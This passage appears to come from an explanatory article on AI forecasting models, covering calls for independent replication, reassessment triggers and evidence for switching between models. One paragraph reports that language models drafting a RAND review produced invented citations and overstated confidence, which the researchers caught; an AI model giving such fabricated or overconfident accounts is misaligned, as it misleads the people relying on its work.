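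Sarma and colleagues also want independent groups to replicate influential models, vary their inputs and look for conditions where they fail. They compare this with climate science, where many teams have tested and improved one another's models over decades. AI forecasting models have had some outside testing, mostly by individuals, who found the odd threshold formula in Davidson's code and the mismatch between the AI 2027 model and its documentation. These discoveries suggest that more systematic checks would find other problems. The checks would also need repeating, because modellers now revise their forecasts every few months.

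Language models drafted most of the RAND review's text. The researchers supplied the outlines, revised the drafts and checked every reference. They report finding invented citations, outdated facts and overstated confidence during this work. Their checks make the review a useful guide to the literature, but it is safer to take particular numbers from the original sources.

An observation that prompts a switch between models should lead to a new forecast, but not automatically to a new policy. Sarma and colleagues recommend explicit triggers for reassessment, such as AI completing software projects that take several weeks, but they warn against automatic "trip wires" because people often disagree about what a milestone means once AI has reached it.

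For the model count, a good reason to switch would be a cluster of new models just below the legal threshold, which would suggest that developers were responding to the law. For the chip limit, a good reason would be several quarters in which growth in experimental compute slowed but algorithmic progress did not slow. For research automation, if a company's AI took over more and more research tasks for a year while its models improved no faster than before, the forecaster would need to switch to a model with stronger bottlenecks.
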